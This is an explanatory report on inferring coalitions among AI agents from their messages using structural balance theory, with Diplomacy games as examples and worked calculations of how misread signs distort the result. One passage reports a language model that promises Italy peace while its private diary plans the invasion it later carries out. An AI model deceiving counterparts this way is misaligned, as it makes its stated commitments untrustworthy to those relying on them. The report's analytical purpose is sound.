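# Inferring alliances and rivalries among AI agents from their messages with structural balance theory

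## What it means to read alliances from messages

Structural balance theory describes how friendly and hostile relations fit together in a group. It starts from groups of three. If two friends both dislike a third person, the group is stable, but if they disagree about that person, it is not. The psychologist Fritz Heider proposed the idea in the 1940s to describe people's attitudes, and researchers have since applied it to classrooms, websites and alliances between states. A newer candidate for this analysis is AI agents, which are AI systems, usually language models (programs that produce text), that send messages and take actions over several steps. When several agents write to one another, an observer might label each pair as friendly or hostile from their messages, use the groups of three to correct those labels and fill in missing ones, and so find alliances that no agent has declared.

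An observer who reads alliances from messages tries to work out who is working with whom from the messages alone. The board game Diplomacy is a small example. Seven players command the European powers on the eve of the First World War. A player acting alone often lacks the units to win a battle, so the players spend much of the game bargaining for help. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software in which language models play all seven powers. In each round the models write to one another, privately or to everyone at once, and then submit orders for their armies and fleets. Each model also keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a five-step scale from Enemy to Ally. The observer sees the messages but not the diaries, ratings or orders.

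*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a paper on what makes simulated societies of language models valid as experiments, points out that human relationships are latent, so people have to infer them from conduct and conversation.

### Signs and triads

A signed network is a set of agents in which each known tie is marked plus for friendly or minus for hostile. Cartwright and Harary (1956), who put Heider's idea into mathematical form in *Structural Balance*, distinguished the opposite of a relation from its absence. Someone who doesn't like another person may dislike them or may simply have no feeling about them. They therefore objected to an earlier experiment that counted "has no sort of bond or relationship with" as a negative tie. Two agents that never write to each other have no tie, so an observer who marks their silence as hostility records a rivalry that doesn't exist. Vaccario, Górski and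 colleagues (2026), in *Structural balance in complex networks*, also distinguish neutral relations from missing ones. A relation is neutral when the observer has looked and found neither warmth nor hostility, but both neutral and missing relations can appear as zeros in the data.

A triad is three agents and the three ties between them. If the agents' names don't matter, there are four types of triad, with zero, one, two or three negative ties. A triad is balanced if the product of its three signs is +1, where a positive tie counts as +1 and a negative tie as −1.

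| Signs | Product | Situation | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | +1 | Three mutual friends | Yes |
| + − − | +1 | Two friends with a common enemy | Yes |
| + + − | −1 | One agent whose two friends are hostile to each other | No |
| − − − | −1 | Three mutual enemies | No, but weak balance allows it |

Multiplying the signs is shorthand for a claim about which triads are under pressure to change. *Positive and Negative Relationships* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) explains this pressure. An agent whose two friends are fighting has a reason to reconcile them or drop one of them. Among three mutual enemies, any two have a reason to team up against the third. Balanced triads have no such pressure. James Davis and others later argued that the pressure among three enemies is often much weaker than the pressure on an agent whose friends are fighting. Their argument led to a looser rule, weak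 balance, which forbids only the triad with exactly two pluses and so allows more than two hostile groups. Under the stricter rule, a fully known network in which every triad is balanced has at most two camps, a theorem the next section discusses.

"Balanced" means that the relationships in a network are consistent with one another, not that they are peaceful. Two camps that are friendly internally and hostile towards each other form a perfectly balanced network, as Vaccario and colleagues stress.

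### The procedure in four steps

Seven players make 21 pairs and 35 triads, but four are enough to show how the inference works. In this invented example, an observer follows only England, France, Germany and Russia.

The observer begins by collecting the messages, but many of them carry no sign, positive or negative. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied human Diplomacy players, whose messages ranged from grand strategy and tactical offers to greetings and chat about television. A reader learns much more about a relationship from a tactical offer than from a remark about television. Agents that divide up programming work may exchange hardly anything except file names and error reports, and a blunt correction between them can be a form of help. An observer who sees only the messages addressed to everyone will also miss whatever the agents arrange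 in private.

Next, the observer gives each pair an expressed sign, which is the friendly or hostile relation that a reader, either a person or a program, infers from what one agent writes to or about the other. Vaccario and colleagues describe methods that score text for sentiment, trust or morality. The output may be one sign per pair, a graded score or a separate sign for every message. The observer then has to decide how to combine forty messages into one sign, how long an old threat still counts, and what to do when France flatters Russia while Russia insults France. Cartwright and Harary allow for one-sided relations by giving each direction its own sign, and by their definition a pair with opposite signs is already unbalanced. The simpler version, with one sign per pair, cannot record the mismatch.

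Suppose England and France promise each other help, Germany and Russia plan a joint campaign, and France and Russia exchange warm letters. Each of these pairs is read as a plus. France threatens Germany, and England and Russia trade accusations, so these two pairs are each read as a minus. Nobody has seen any messages between England and Germany.

If we treat these marks as the agents' real alignments, we assume that each expressed sign matches the agent's stance, meaning the position it acts on or reports when the other agents cannot see it. This is a large assumption in a game that rewards deceit. In one exchange that Niculae and colleagues quote, a human playing Austria answers an ally's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan!", thanks them, and immediately invades their territory.

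Now the triads come in, and they do two jobs. One is to fill gaps. In a balanced triad the missing sign equals the product of the other two, so for England and Germany the observer can go by way of France:

England–Germany = (England–France) × (France–Germany) = (+1) × (−1) = −1

The route through Russia also gives (−1) × (+1) = −1, so the observer tentatively infers a minus. If both known signs had been minuses, the product rule would have given a plus, on the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Weak balance leaves that sign open, so an observer who expects three or more camps cannot infer it from the triad alone.

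Structural balance theory can also flag conflicts between inferred ties. England, France and Russia have two positive ties and one negative, as do France, Germany and Russia, so both triads are unbalanced. Making the France–Russia tie negative is the only single change that balances both, because it is the only tie they share. The France–Russia letters are therefore the ones to recheck. The reader may have mistaken diplomatic courtesy for friendship, or France may have been lying. France may also really be on good terms with two powers that hate each other, in which case changing the sign would replace a true observation with a false one. The balance calculation is the same in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

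This step assumes that relations tend towards balance, and whether they do depends partly on what a minus means. Easley and Kleinberg give an example from Epinions, a product-rating site where users could mark one another as trusted or distrusted. Suppose A distrusts B and B distrusts C. If distrust reflects political opposition, A should probably trust C, since the two may well be on the same side. If it means "I know more about this than you do", A should distrust C even more than B. A minus between agents that check one another's work could easily be of the second sort, and the product rule would then give a plus between A and C where there should be a minus.

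Vaccario and colleagues warn that signs predicted from the triads are only as reliable as the signs already present. The minus between England and Germany follows from four earlier readings and adds no new evidence about either power. They also warn against using the same information twice. If the reader already had the known alliances in mind when marking the France–Russia letters, some of the agreement among the triads comes from that prior knowledge.

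Finally, the observer divides the agents into groups so that, as far as possible, the pluses lie inside groups and the minuses between them. Here England and France form one group and Germany and Russia the other, and the plus between France and Russia is the only tie that doesn't fit. A network's frustration index is the smallest number of ties whose sign must change to make it balanced, and here it is 1. With only four agents, the observer can find the division by hand. The remaining assumption, which the signs don't guarantee, is that the groups are coalitions whose members will act together when it matters.

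No published study appears to run all four steps on AI agents and then check the groups against coalitions known in advance. Existing studies test individual steps or parts of the chain, so a good result on one step is weak evidence that the whole chain works.

### What agents write, what they hold and what they do

An observer who asks whether France is "really" friendly to Italy may mean the expressed sign, the stance, or the behavioural sign, which is the relation inferred from what one agent does to another.

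Diplomacy is useful because its moves leave a record of the behavioural sign. Niculae and colleagues count supporting another player's unit as a friendly act, and invading a player's territory or supporting that player's enemy as a hostile one. They leave out ambiguous moves, such as when two players order units into the same empty territory, because the players may be fighting over it or may be allies blocking each other to keep it empty. These labels do no harm in their study of betrayal between two players, but using them to test balance theory would be partly circular. If supporting my enemy counts as hostility towards me, then the triad of the supporter, my enemy and me is balanced by definition.

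Stance is harder to determine. *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues, 2026) approaches it by asking an agent for two replies at each turn of a debate. The public reply joins the shared history, while the off-the-record reply is never shown to the other participant. The researchers treat the private reply as another output, produced for a different audience, rather than as privileged access to what the model believes. Likewise, "stance" here implies nothing about inner belief.

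One game from Duffy and colleagues has all three kinds of evidence. A model named Kimi-K2 played France and a weaker one, Devstral-Small, played Italy. In the game's autumn 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies and threatened war if it refused. In return, France offered to shift an army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. Italy complied in full, but France invaded in spring 1908. Kimi-K2 had written in its private diary that its army in Tuscany "is positioned to threaten Italy" and that it planned to send the army on to Rome.

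A reader could give the 1906 message a minus sign for its threat or a plus sign for its offer of peace. Once Italy accepted, the written terms were peaceful, but the diary entry and the invasion were plainly hostile. An observer who trusted the written agreement would have recorded a friendly tie between two powers when one was about to attack the other.

Stance and behaviour can also differ without any deceit. A power may be hostile to another at the far corner of the map but never get the chance to show it. In the software that Duffy and colleagues built, a model that returns an invalid order gets another try, and if that fails, its unit holds its position. An ally can therefore sincerely promise support but fail to deliver it because of a formatting mistake.

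### Coalitions and agents that merely behave alike

In this report, a coalition is a subgroup whose members act for one another's benefit or for a shared aim. This is close to ordinary usage in the field. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), for example, describes coalition formation as agents dynamically forming cooperative groups. Behaving alike is a much weaker condition. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (Berg, Schneider and Bailey, 2026) notes that unconnected agents may produce similar outputs because they have common training data, a shared prompt, the same environment or similar rewards. That paper instead looks for coalitions in the statistical dependence between agents' internal states, so what it calls a coalition need not involve any mutual help.

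Observers are unusually likely to mistake likeness for alliance among language models, because the players are often copies of one model. In the benchmark that Duffy and colleagues ran, one model under test played France and the same small model played all six opponents. Each power gets standard instructions to expand aggressively. Six copies of one model with the same orders will tend to write in the same tone and make similar moves, so an observer who groups agents by resemblance could identify a bloc of six that nobody formed. The observer could also miss a real coalition, because its members may divide the work, one attacking while another sends soothing letters, and look nothing alike.

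Balance theory can also mistake a shared enemy for an alliance. Suppose Austria and Russia both attack Turkey because Turkey is weak and next door, and the two have never exchanged a word. The product of two minuses is a plus, so the strict rule marks them as friends and puts them in one group, though they might be racing each other for the same cities. Better evidence would be an act in which one agent gives something up and helps another. A support order is an example, because a unit that supports someone else's attack gives up its own move that turn. A single support order may be just a trade, but a long run of them in both directions is hard to explain without some kind of alliance.

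## What balance theory predicts about groups of three and larger groups

### From one person's view to a group's ties

Structural balance theory began as a claim about one person's mind. In *Attitudes and Cognitive Organization*, Heider (1946) considered a person, p, with attitudes towards another person, o, and a third item, x, which may be an object, an idea or someone else. If p admires o but dislikes something o made, the attitudes clash. Heider expected p to change one of the attitudes, act to change the situation, or see it differently, for example by deciding that o wasn't responsible. If p can do none of these, the tension remains.

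All of this happens in what Heider calls p's "life space", the situation as p sees it. The statement that o likes p means that p believes o likes p. The theory predicts how p will make sense of o's feelings, but not what o actually feels.

Heider also noticed that shared tastes can drive people apart. Friends tend to like the same things, but if o owns something that p wants and only one of them can have it, p may come to dislike o. Likewise, agents that compete for the same territory fight because they agree on what is worth having.

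Cartwright and Harary extended the theory from one person's mind to whole groups. They drew people as points and relations as signed lines, so the three signs in a triad can come from three different people. In Heider's version, imbalance always makes someone uncomfortable, but a triad in a group can be unbalanced without anyone noticing. If B is friendly with both A and C and doesn't know that they hate each other, B has no reason to act. Cartwright and Harary left it to future research whether groups move towards balance. Vaccario and colleagues judge that the evidence since then is much stronger for triads than for whole networks.

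In an experiment by Jordan, part of the evidence available in 1956, people imagined themselves in 64 situations and rated how unpleasant each would be. Cartwright and Harary set aside the situations in which Jordan had counted "no bond" as a negative tie. Among the rest, balanced situations averaged 39 and unbalanced ones 66, with higher scores meaning more unpleasant. Under Jordan's own classification, the averages were closer, at 46 and 57. People therefore seem to dislike imbalance when they imagine being part of it, which supports Heider, but the experiment doesn't show that a group will rearrange its friendships.

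A language model may have no discomfort to relieve, but incentives might still give an observer reason to expect balance among AI agents. Vaccario and colleagues describe a game, devised by Hiller, that does not depend on psychological tension. Agents choose their friends in order to take resources from weaker enemies. In every Nash equilibrium (an outcome in which no agent gains by changing only its own choices), either all the agents are friends or they form groups whose members are friends with each other and enemies of everyone else.

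Balance is also different from triadic closure, the tendency of two people with a mutual friend to become acquainted. Closure predicts that a tie will form, while balance predicts its sign. Suppose A and C both write to B but not yet to each other. Closure suggests that they will start. If B is A's friend and C's enemy, balance suggests that the messages between A and C will be hostile. If agents with a shared correspondent usually write to each other, that is evidence of closure but not of balance.

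### Why balance leads to two groups

Harary proved the central theorem in 1953. It applies to complete networks, in which every pair of agents has a sign. If every triad in such a network is balanced, then either all the agents are friends or they divide into two groups, with only pluses inside each group and only minuses between them.

Easley and Kleinberg prove it by looking at the network from one agent's position. Pick any agent and call it A. Put A and all its friends in group X, and all its enemies in group Y. Since A has a tie to everyone, every agent now has a place. It remains to check the pairs that don't include A:

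1. Take two friends of A, B and C. If they were enemies, the triad of A, B and C would have two pluses and a minus, which is unbalanced. So they are friends.
2. Take two enemies of A, D and E. If they were enemies of each other, the triad of A, D and E would have three minuses, which is also unbalanced. So they are friends.
3. Take a friend of A, B, and an enemy of A, D. If these two were friends, the triad of A, B and D would have two pluses and a minus. So they are enemies.

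That covers every pair. If A has no enemies, Y is empty and everyone is friends. Conversely, every triad in a network with this two-group structure is balanced, because three agents from one group have three pluses among them, while two from one group and one from the other have one plus and two minuses.

An observer who hopes to find undeclared coalitions relies on this result, because a condition on each group of three agents determines the structure of the whole network.

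Observers rarely have a sign for every pair, though, and in an incomplete network checking the triads isn't enough. For example, four agents might form a square in which A–B, B–C and C–D are pluses, D–A is a minus, and the diagonals are unknown. No triad has all three of its signs, so none is visibly unbalanced. But the pluses put all four agents in one group, while the minus puts A and D in different groups. Cartwright and Harary therefore defined balance with cycles, which are chains of ties that return to their starting point. A cycle is positive if its signs multiply to plus, and a network is balanced if all its cycles are positive.

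We can check whether a cycle allows a two-group division by going around it and assigning each agent to a group, switching groups at every minus. If the number of minuses is odd, we return to the first agent and find that it should be in the other group. Harary proved that a two-group division is always possible if a network has no such cycles.

Equivalently, a group is balanced if and only if all routes between the same two agents have the same sign. Cartwright and Harary give the example of people who adopt their friends' opinions and reject their enemies'. In a balanced group, one person's opinion then has the same effect on a distant member whichever chain of people passes it along.

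Real data will usually contain some unbalanced triads, and the theorem allows for only a few. Easley and Kleinberg show that if at least 99.9% of the triads in a complete network are balanced, the network is close to one of the two ideal shapes, with the expected sign on at least 90% of the relevant pairs. More generally, if the share ε of unbalanced triads is below 1/8, the proof allows deviations of up to the cube root of ε. This helps little with small groups. Seven agents have 35 triads, and one out-of-place tie in an otherwise balanced network unbalances five of them, or one in seven, which is over the limit. An observer of seven agents therefore has to look for the best division directly.

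### When there are more than two groups

The proof above needs one change to cover weak balance, the looser rule that James Davis published in 1967. Only Step 2 relied on the ban on three minuses. Weak balance lifts that ban, so A's enemies may be friends or enemies of one another. A and its friends still form a group whose members like each other and are hostile to everyone else. We can set that group aside, pick one of the remaining agents, and repeat until nobody remains. This divides the agents into friendly groups, each hostile to all the others.

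This also explains why "the enemy of my enemy is my friend" is the rule that fails. The other sayings that summarise the theory, such as "the friend of my friend is my friend" and "the enemy of ...", rule out the triad with two pluses and a minus. Only the saying about enemies of enemies rules out three minuses. Heider was already unsure about that case. He derived his balanced triads by treating liking like equality, which allows three negative relations because three things can all differ from one another. He still left the case out of his definition because it seemed too "indetermined" to make a good psychological balance.

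*Weakly Negative Circles Versus Best Clustering in Signed Graphs* (2024) states that, for incomplete networks, Davis's condition is that no cycle has exactly one minus. In a cycle with one minus, such as the square above, a chain of friends links two enemies, so its members can't be divided consistently into any number of groups. A cycle with three minuses is unbalanced in the strict sense, but Davis's condition allows it because its members can belong to three groups.

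Weak balance fits more networks because it predicts less. Seven agents that all hate one another satisfy it perfectly, as seven groups of one.

### Filling in the missing signs

An observer predicts a missing sign by multiplying the two known ones, as in the four-power example. Only a prediction from two minuses depends on the strict rule. If the network is balanced, the prediction is the same whichever third agent the observer uses, because all routes between two agents have the same sign.

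Suppose the messages among five agents, A to E, give six signs: AB+, BC+, AD−, CD−, DE+ and BE−. Five agents make ten pairs, so the signs for AC, AE, BD and CE are missing. A and C share a friend in B, which predicts a plus between them. They also share an enemy in D, which predicts a plus again under the strict rule. The route through E gives no prediction yet, because AE and CE are also missing. The table lists every route.

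| Missing tie | Routes through known ties | Route through newly filled ties | Predicted sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | by B: (+)(+) = +; by D: (−)(−) = + | by E: (−)(−) = + | + |
| AE | by B: (+)(−) = −; by D: (−)(+) = − | by C: (+)(−) = − | − |
| BD | by A: (+)(−) = −; by C: (+)(−) = −; by E: (−)(+) = − | none | − |
| CE | by B: (+)(−) = −; by D: (−)(+) = − | by A: (+)(−) = − | − |

All the routes from A to C give a plus. As in the proof, the first group is A and its friends, {A, B, C}, and the second is A's enemies, {D, E}, who are friends with each other. All four pluses (AB, AC, BC and DE) lie inside the groups, and all six minuses lie between them. The plus between A and C doesn't depend on the disputed rule, because only the routes through D or E use that rule and the route through B gives the same result without it.

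The agreement of all nine routes through known ties is weaker confirmation than the number of routes suggests, because they reuse the same six readings. Four of the six ties, such as AB, BC, CD and DE, are enough to connect the five agents in a chain, and those four could have any signs without creating a contradiction. Only the remaining two, AD and BE, can agree or disagree with them. Of the 64 ways to put signs on the six ties, 16 produce complete agreement, so an observer who marked the ties by tossing a coin would get complete agreement one time in four. Agreement is still useful, since any single misread sign would make some of the routes conflict.

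### Finding groups when the signs conflict

When no division fits every sign, the observer looks for the one with the fewest misfits, which are pluses between groups and minuses inside them. Changing the sign of every misfit balances the network, so the lowest misfit count for any division into two groups is also the smallest number of sign changes that would balance it. This number is called the frustration index.

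Finding out whether the index is zero is easy. The observer places one agent in a group, follows the ties outwards, puts friends together and enemies apart, and checks whether a contradiction appears. Finding the minimum when contradictions are unavoidable is much harder. A tie usually belongs to several triads, and changing it can balance some while unbalancing others, so the observer can't fix the triads one at a time. Trying every division works for small groups. Five agents have 16 possible divisions into at most two groups and seven have 64, but a hundred have more than 10²⁹. The problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a quick method.

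In practice this is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Vaccario and colleagues report exact solutions for networks of up to 100,000 ties and approximate ones for up to about 700,000. For a few dozen agents, the accuracy of the signs is a bigger worry than the calculation.

The same search works for any number of groups, and computer scientists call that version correlation clustering. In one small network from Vaccario and colleagues, the best arrangement has four misfits with a single group, one with two groups and none with three. Allowing another group never makes the best fit worse, because the extra group can stay empty. Counting misfits alone therefore favours more groups, so an observer needs other evidence to work out how many coalitions there are.

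An approximate answer also needs to be checked. *Weakly Negative Circles Versus Best Clustering in Signed Graphs* gives a lower bound on the number of misfits to check it against. Any cycle with exactly one minus contains at least one misfit, however the agents are divided. If the observer finds three such cycles that share no ties, there must be at least three misfits, so a division with exactly three can't be improved.

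The observer may also want to count some misfits as more serious than others. Vaccario and colleagues describe a version by Doreian and Mrvar that gives different weights to positive ties between groups and negative ties within them. Among agents that are polite to everybody, a friendly message between groups is weak evidence of friendship, so it would make sense to count a positive tie between groups as the smaller error.

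Even an exact minimum may not determine who belongs to which group. *Some dynamics of social balance processes* (Hummon and Doreian, 2003) gives a network of seven people in which four divisions tie for best, each with one misfit. Person 2 is in a group of six in one division, a group of three in another and a pair in a third, and is alone in the fourth. A program that prints only one of these divisions would make person 2's allegiance look settled, although the signs fit all four equally well.

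### When ties run one way

Messages have a sender and a receiver, and A may be friendlier to B than B is to A. Cartwright and Harary handled this by ignoring the direction of the ties when tracing a cycle. Others count only triads in which a two-step chain can be compared with a direct tie from the same sender, as when A writes to B, B writes to C, and A also writes to C. There are 16 ways to arrange one-way and two-way ties among three agents, and Vaccario and colleagues find that one published method assesses 11 of them while another assesses four. Two observers who interpret every message the same way could therefore report different amounts of balance.

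In *Collusion Relations and their Applications to Balance Theory*, Joinet and Olarte (2026) derive balance from hostile ties alone. They start from a relation in which one agent attacks another, who need not attack back. The relation is collusive if any two agents that share one target share all their targets. For example, if A and B both attack D, and A also attacks E, then B must attack E too. When no agent attacks itself, a collusive relation produces a weakly balanced network, or a strictly balanced one if all the attacks are also mutual.

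If three agents, A, B and C, all attack one another, then A and C share B as a target. Because A also attacks C, the condition would require C to attack itself, so it fails. But if A attacks only B, B attacks only C, and C attacks only A, no two agents share a target and the condition holds. All three are still at odds with one another, which weak balance permits.

This test is useful, though strict, for an observer who can see attacks but not friendly messages. Two agents that attack the same weak neighbour for separate reasons will usually have different targets elsewhere, so they fail the test, which is the right result if the observer wants to know whether they are allies.

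### Groups that stay unbalanced

The two-group theorem describes networks that are already balanced. It doesn't guarantee that a group will become balanced, even if every agent tries to reduce the number of unbalanced triads. *The Energy Landscape of Social Balance* (Marvel, Strogatz and Kleinberg, 2009) studies complete networks in which one tie changes at a time. Some of these networks get stuck while still unbalanced, because no single change would reduce the share of unbalanced triads. Physicists call this a jammed state.

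In a simple case, nine agents form three trios, with friendly ties inside each trio and hostile ties between them. The 27 triads with one agent from each trio are unbalanced because they have three hostile ties. If one agent from the first trio makes peace with one from the second, the change affects the seven triads that contain their tie. The four that include another member of either agent's trio become unbalanced, and the three that include a member of the third trio become balanced, so the number of unbalanced triads rises from 27 to 28. Breaking up a friendship is worse, because all seven of its triads are balanced and would become unbalanced. The group can therefore leave this state only if an agent accepts a change that increases the number of unbalanced triads. If the agent that made peace then befriends the other two members of the second trio, the count falls to 27 and then 24,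 and the first two trios can go on to merge.

Under weak balance, the nine agents have nothing to resolve because they form three groups. But a group can also get stuck with the kind of triad that both versions forbid. Marvel and colleagues found a case with six agents. Five of them form a ring in which each is friendly with its two neighbours and hostile to the other two, and the sixth is hostile to everyone. Half of the 20 triads are unbalanced. In five of these, an agent is friendly with two others who are hostile to each other, as France was in the four-power example. Every tie belongs to two balanced triads and two unbalanced ones, so changing any one tie leaves the number of unbalanced triads the same. Agents can eventually leave this arrangement if they are willing to make such neutral changes, but they will stay in it if they insist that each change reduce the number.

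Jammed states are possible only in complete networks of six agents or of eight or more. Strict jammed states, where every change makes the balance worse, are possible only with nine agents or with eleven or more. Seven Diplomacy powers with a sign for every pair would therefore always have some change that helps. This result for seven agents depends on every pair having a two-way tie. Vaccario and colleagues report that groups with missing ties typically got stuck in one model, where each agent judged balance from its own position. They also report that models with one-way ties have jammed states from five agents upwards.

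How often groups would get stuck depends on their initial ties. *Social Balance on Networks* (2022) shows that jammed states greatly outnumber balanced ones in large groups. Large groups that start with random ties still almost always avoid jammed states. But if few ties are friendly at the start, the chance of ending in a particular jammed state is greater than zero, no matter how large the group is. Agents that begin as rivals may therefore be more likely to settle into a stable arrangement that isn't balanced.

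A group can also stop changing because its members know different things. In the seven-person network that Hummon and Doreian use, person 1 could restore balance by making peace with person 2, or person 2 could do it by falling out with person 4. If both act at once, the network is as unbalanced as before. If each knows only about their own change, each sees a balanced group and has no reason to change anything else. Heider's theory then holds for both people, but the group-level version fails. Agents that negotiate in private letters could easily end up like this, and an observer who read all the letters would find an unbalanced triad even after reading every sign correctly.

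## How misread messages distort the inferred groups

The routes and divisions in the previous section all start from signs that someone read from messages, and some of those signs will be wrong. We can assume that the reader gets the sign for a pair wrong with probability q. In the simplest case, errors are random, and one mistake makes no other more likely. Formulas and examples below without a named source are calculations from the definitions, not published findings.

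### Random errors

Write each reading as the true sign times an error term, which is +1 if the reader is right and −1 if it is wrong. The error term averages (1−q) − q = 1−2q. The reader gets a triad's balance right if the three error terms multiply to +1, which happens when it misreads none of the ties or exactly two of them. The average of a product of independent terms is the product of their averages, here (1−2q)³. A quantity that is always +1 or −1 and averages m must be +1 with probability (1+m)/2, so:

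P(correct balance for a triad) = (1 + (1−2q)³) / 2

Predicting a missing tie in a balanced network from one third agent takes two readings instead of three:

P(correct sign for a missing tie) = (1 + (1−2q)²) / 2

*Predicting Positive and Negative Links with Noisy Queries* (Tsourakakis, Mitzenmacher and colleagues, 2017) gives the second formula as (1−q)² + q², because the prediction is right if both readings are right or both are wrong. Its model, like strict balance, has two groups. The paper improves the prediction by taking a majority vote over many third agents.

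| Error rate q | Triad's balance correct | Missing tie correct, one third agent | Missing tie correct, majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 82% | 96% |
| 20% | 61% | 68% | 81% |
| 30% | 53% | 58% | 65% |

In a seven-player game, every pair has five third agents. The two-step routes through them share no ties, so their errors are independent and the vote helps. But with a 20% error rate, a vote of all five is right only about 80% of the time, roughly the same as one direct reading. With a 30% error rate, the vote is less accurate than a direct reading. Reaching 95% accuracy with a 20% error rate would take about twenty third agents.

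Each added tie makes a route less accurate. A route of three ties is right only 61% of the time when 20% of ties are misread, but there are usually more such routes to combine. In a signed network of Wikipedia users, Tsourakakis and colleagues trained a program that predicted signs correctly 57% of the time using triads alone and 74% of the time using only routes of three ties. Longer routes can also share ties, so one misreading can corrupt several of them. Vaccario and colleagues describe a proof that multiplying signs along the shortest route is the best possible rule in networks without loops, but loses accuracy when several routes overlap.

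Random errors also pull the measured share of balanced triads towards 50%. A perfectly balanced network read with a 20% error rate will show about 61% balanced triads on average, so a low score may result from misreading. An observer who knows the error rate, q, can correct for it by dividing the excess over 50% by (1−2q)³. At a 20% error rate, this changes a measured 58% to 87%, but it also makes any sampling error nearly five times larger.

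### One misread message

In the five-agent example, the groups were {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and the observer knew six signs: AB+, BC+, AD−, CD−, DE+ and BE−. Suppose E turns down a request from B very politely, and the reader marks BE as a plus. Two divisions now fit equally well:

| Division | Only misfit |
|---|---|
| {A, B, C} and {D, E} | BE, a plus between groups |
| {A, B, C, E} and {D} | DE, a plus between groups |

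Every other division has at least two misfits. The frustration index has risen from 0 to 1, and one polite message has left E's side undecided. The predictions for E's missing ties also conflict, because A and E look like friends when their tie is inferred through B and enemies when it is inferred through D. If the reader errs 10% of the time and the observer initially favours none of the 16 divisions, the two divisions with only one misfit each have a probability of about 40%.

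As in the earlier square with unknown diagonals, the contradiction appears only in longer cycles, such as A–B–E–D–A. Changing either of E's two ties would remove it, so the observer knows to recheck those ties. One more correct reading would also be enough to choose between the two divisions. If the observer found a hostile message between A and E, the true division would still have one misfit and the alternative would have two.

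### Errors that balance cannot reveal

Now suppose the reader misreads both of E's ties, so that BE becomes a plus and DE a minus. The division into {A, B, C, E} and {D} then fits every sign, because the second error removes the contradiction that the first one caused, but it puts E in the wrong group.

In any network, if one agent misstates all its ties, writing warmly to its enemies and coldly to its friends, every triad keeps its balance but the method puts the agent in the wrong group. Each triad that includes the agent contains exactly two of its ties, so two signs change and the product of the triad's three signs stays the same. Triads without the agent don't change.

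Two sign patterns are switching equivalent if reversing all the ties of one or more agents turns one into the other. Seven agents can be divided in 64 ways, and the resulting sign patterns are all switching equivalent and perfectly balanced, so balance gives no reason to prefer one division to another.

Few agents would insult all their friends to keep up a disguise. Flattering everyone is easier, but it makes the signs inconsistent. Suppose the observer has all ten signs for the five agents, and D writes warmly to everyone. Three of the ten triads become unbalanced. The best division is then {A, B, C, D} and {E}, whose only misfit is the friendly tie between D and E. Keeping D with its real ally would leave three misfits. An observer who changes as few signs as possible would therefore change D's one accurate tie and keep the three false ones. If the other signs are all right, a lone flatterer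 ends up in whichever group contains more of the other agents.

Errors can also come from the reader. If the language models are polite to everyone, the reader might mark every hostile tie as friendly. Every triad then has three positive ties, so the network looks like a single, perfectly balanced group. Averaging over more messages doesn't help, because the reader makes the same mistake with each new polite message. Rereading the old messages doesn't help either. Tsourakakis and colleagues allow only one reading per pair in their model, partly because repeating questions does little to reduce errors in crowdsourcing.

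A partial bias can be just as misleading. For example, seven agents might form camps of four and three, with friendly ties within each camp and hostile ties between them. Two readers recognise every friendly tie, but one misreads 10% of the hostile ties as friendly and the other misreads 90%. A triad with two hostile ties still looks balanced if the reader catches both or misses both, so both readers find about 85% of triads balanced on average. High measured balance therefore doesn't show that the signs are correct.

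### How much balance to expect by chance

The two readers do differ in how many friendly ties they report, and a null model, a randomised version of the network, makes use of that difference. Suppose a share p of the ties is positive and the signs fall at random. The chance of three pluses in a triad is then p³, and the chance of exactly one is p(1−p)² for each of the three places it could be. Adding these two balanced cases gives:

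Expected share of balanced triads = p³ + 3p(1−p)²

If half the ties are friendly, 50% of triads will be balanced by chance. If 90% are friendly, the share rises to 0.729 + 0.027, or about 76%, even without any groups. The reader that missed 90% of the hostile ties labels about 94% of all ties as friendly. At that rate, 85% of triads would be balanced by chance, so its score is no evidence of structure. The better reader labels about 49% of ties as friendly, and its score of 85% is well above the 50% expected by chance.

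The first table also shows 76%, for a perfectly balanced network read with a 10% error rate. The two formulas are the same, with 1−q in place of p. An observer who finds that 76% of triads are balanced could be seeing two clear camps whose messages were occasionally misread, or friendly agents with a few scattered quarrels.

Small groups make the comparison even harder. If exactly two of the 21 ties among seven agents are hostile, the share of balanced triads can only be 77% (when the two ties share an agent) or 71% (when they don't). Finding 77% therefore shows only that one agent is in both hostile ties.

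This simple baseline also assumes that every agent is equally likely to be hostile. Vaccario and colleagues report that dropping this assumption can reverse the result. In studies of social networks, triads of mutual enemies were more common than chance under a null model in which everyone had the same share of friendly ties, which supports weak balance. They were rarer than chance when the null model preserved each person's own share, which supports strict balance. One habitually rude agent could have a similar effect on a network of messages.

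The way ties are counted also affects the results. In data from the technology site Slashdot, two studies disagreed about two of the four types of triad. Vaccario and colleagues traced the disagreement to pairs of users who had rated each other. Counting their two ratings as separate ties gave about 1.5 million triads, while merging them gave about 580,000. Agents that answer each other's messages would create the same ambiguity for most pairs.

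### Confidence intervals for balance

A score above the baseline might still be luck. Chen, Wang and Tang (2024), in *Nonparametric Inference for Balance in Signed Networks*, treat the observed network as one outcome of a random process and calculate a confidence interval for the share of balanced triads that the process would produce on average. In their model, each member has a hidden position, and the positions of two members determine how likely they are to have a tie and how likely that tie is to be hostile. Earlier tests mostly checked whether a network was more balanced than expected by chance, while this method also estimates by how much.

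For 100 US senators, with signs based on how often they sponsored the same bills, the 95% interval is 79% to 94%, against a chance baseline of 50%. For Wikipedia users voting on who should become an administrator, the interval is 73% to 78%. Because 78% of those votes were positive, the chance baseline is 59%, so the excess over chance is much smaller than for the senators.

The interval describes the signs as the observer recorded them, including any misreadings. If the observer records every tie as friendly, the recorded network is perfectly balanced, and the interval does not correct for any ties that were misread. Chen and colleagues simulated only networks with at least 40 members, so the intervals may not be reliable for seven agents.

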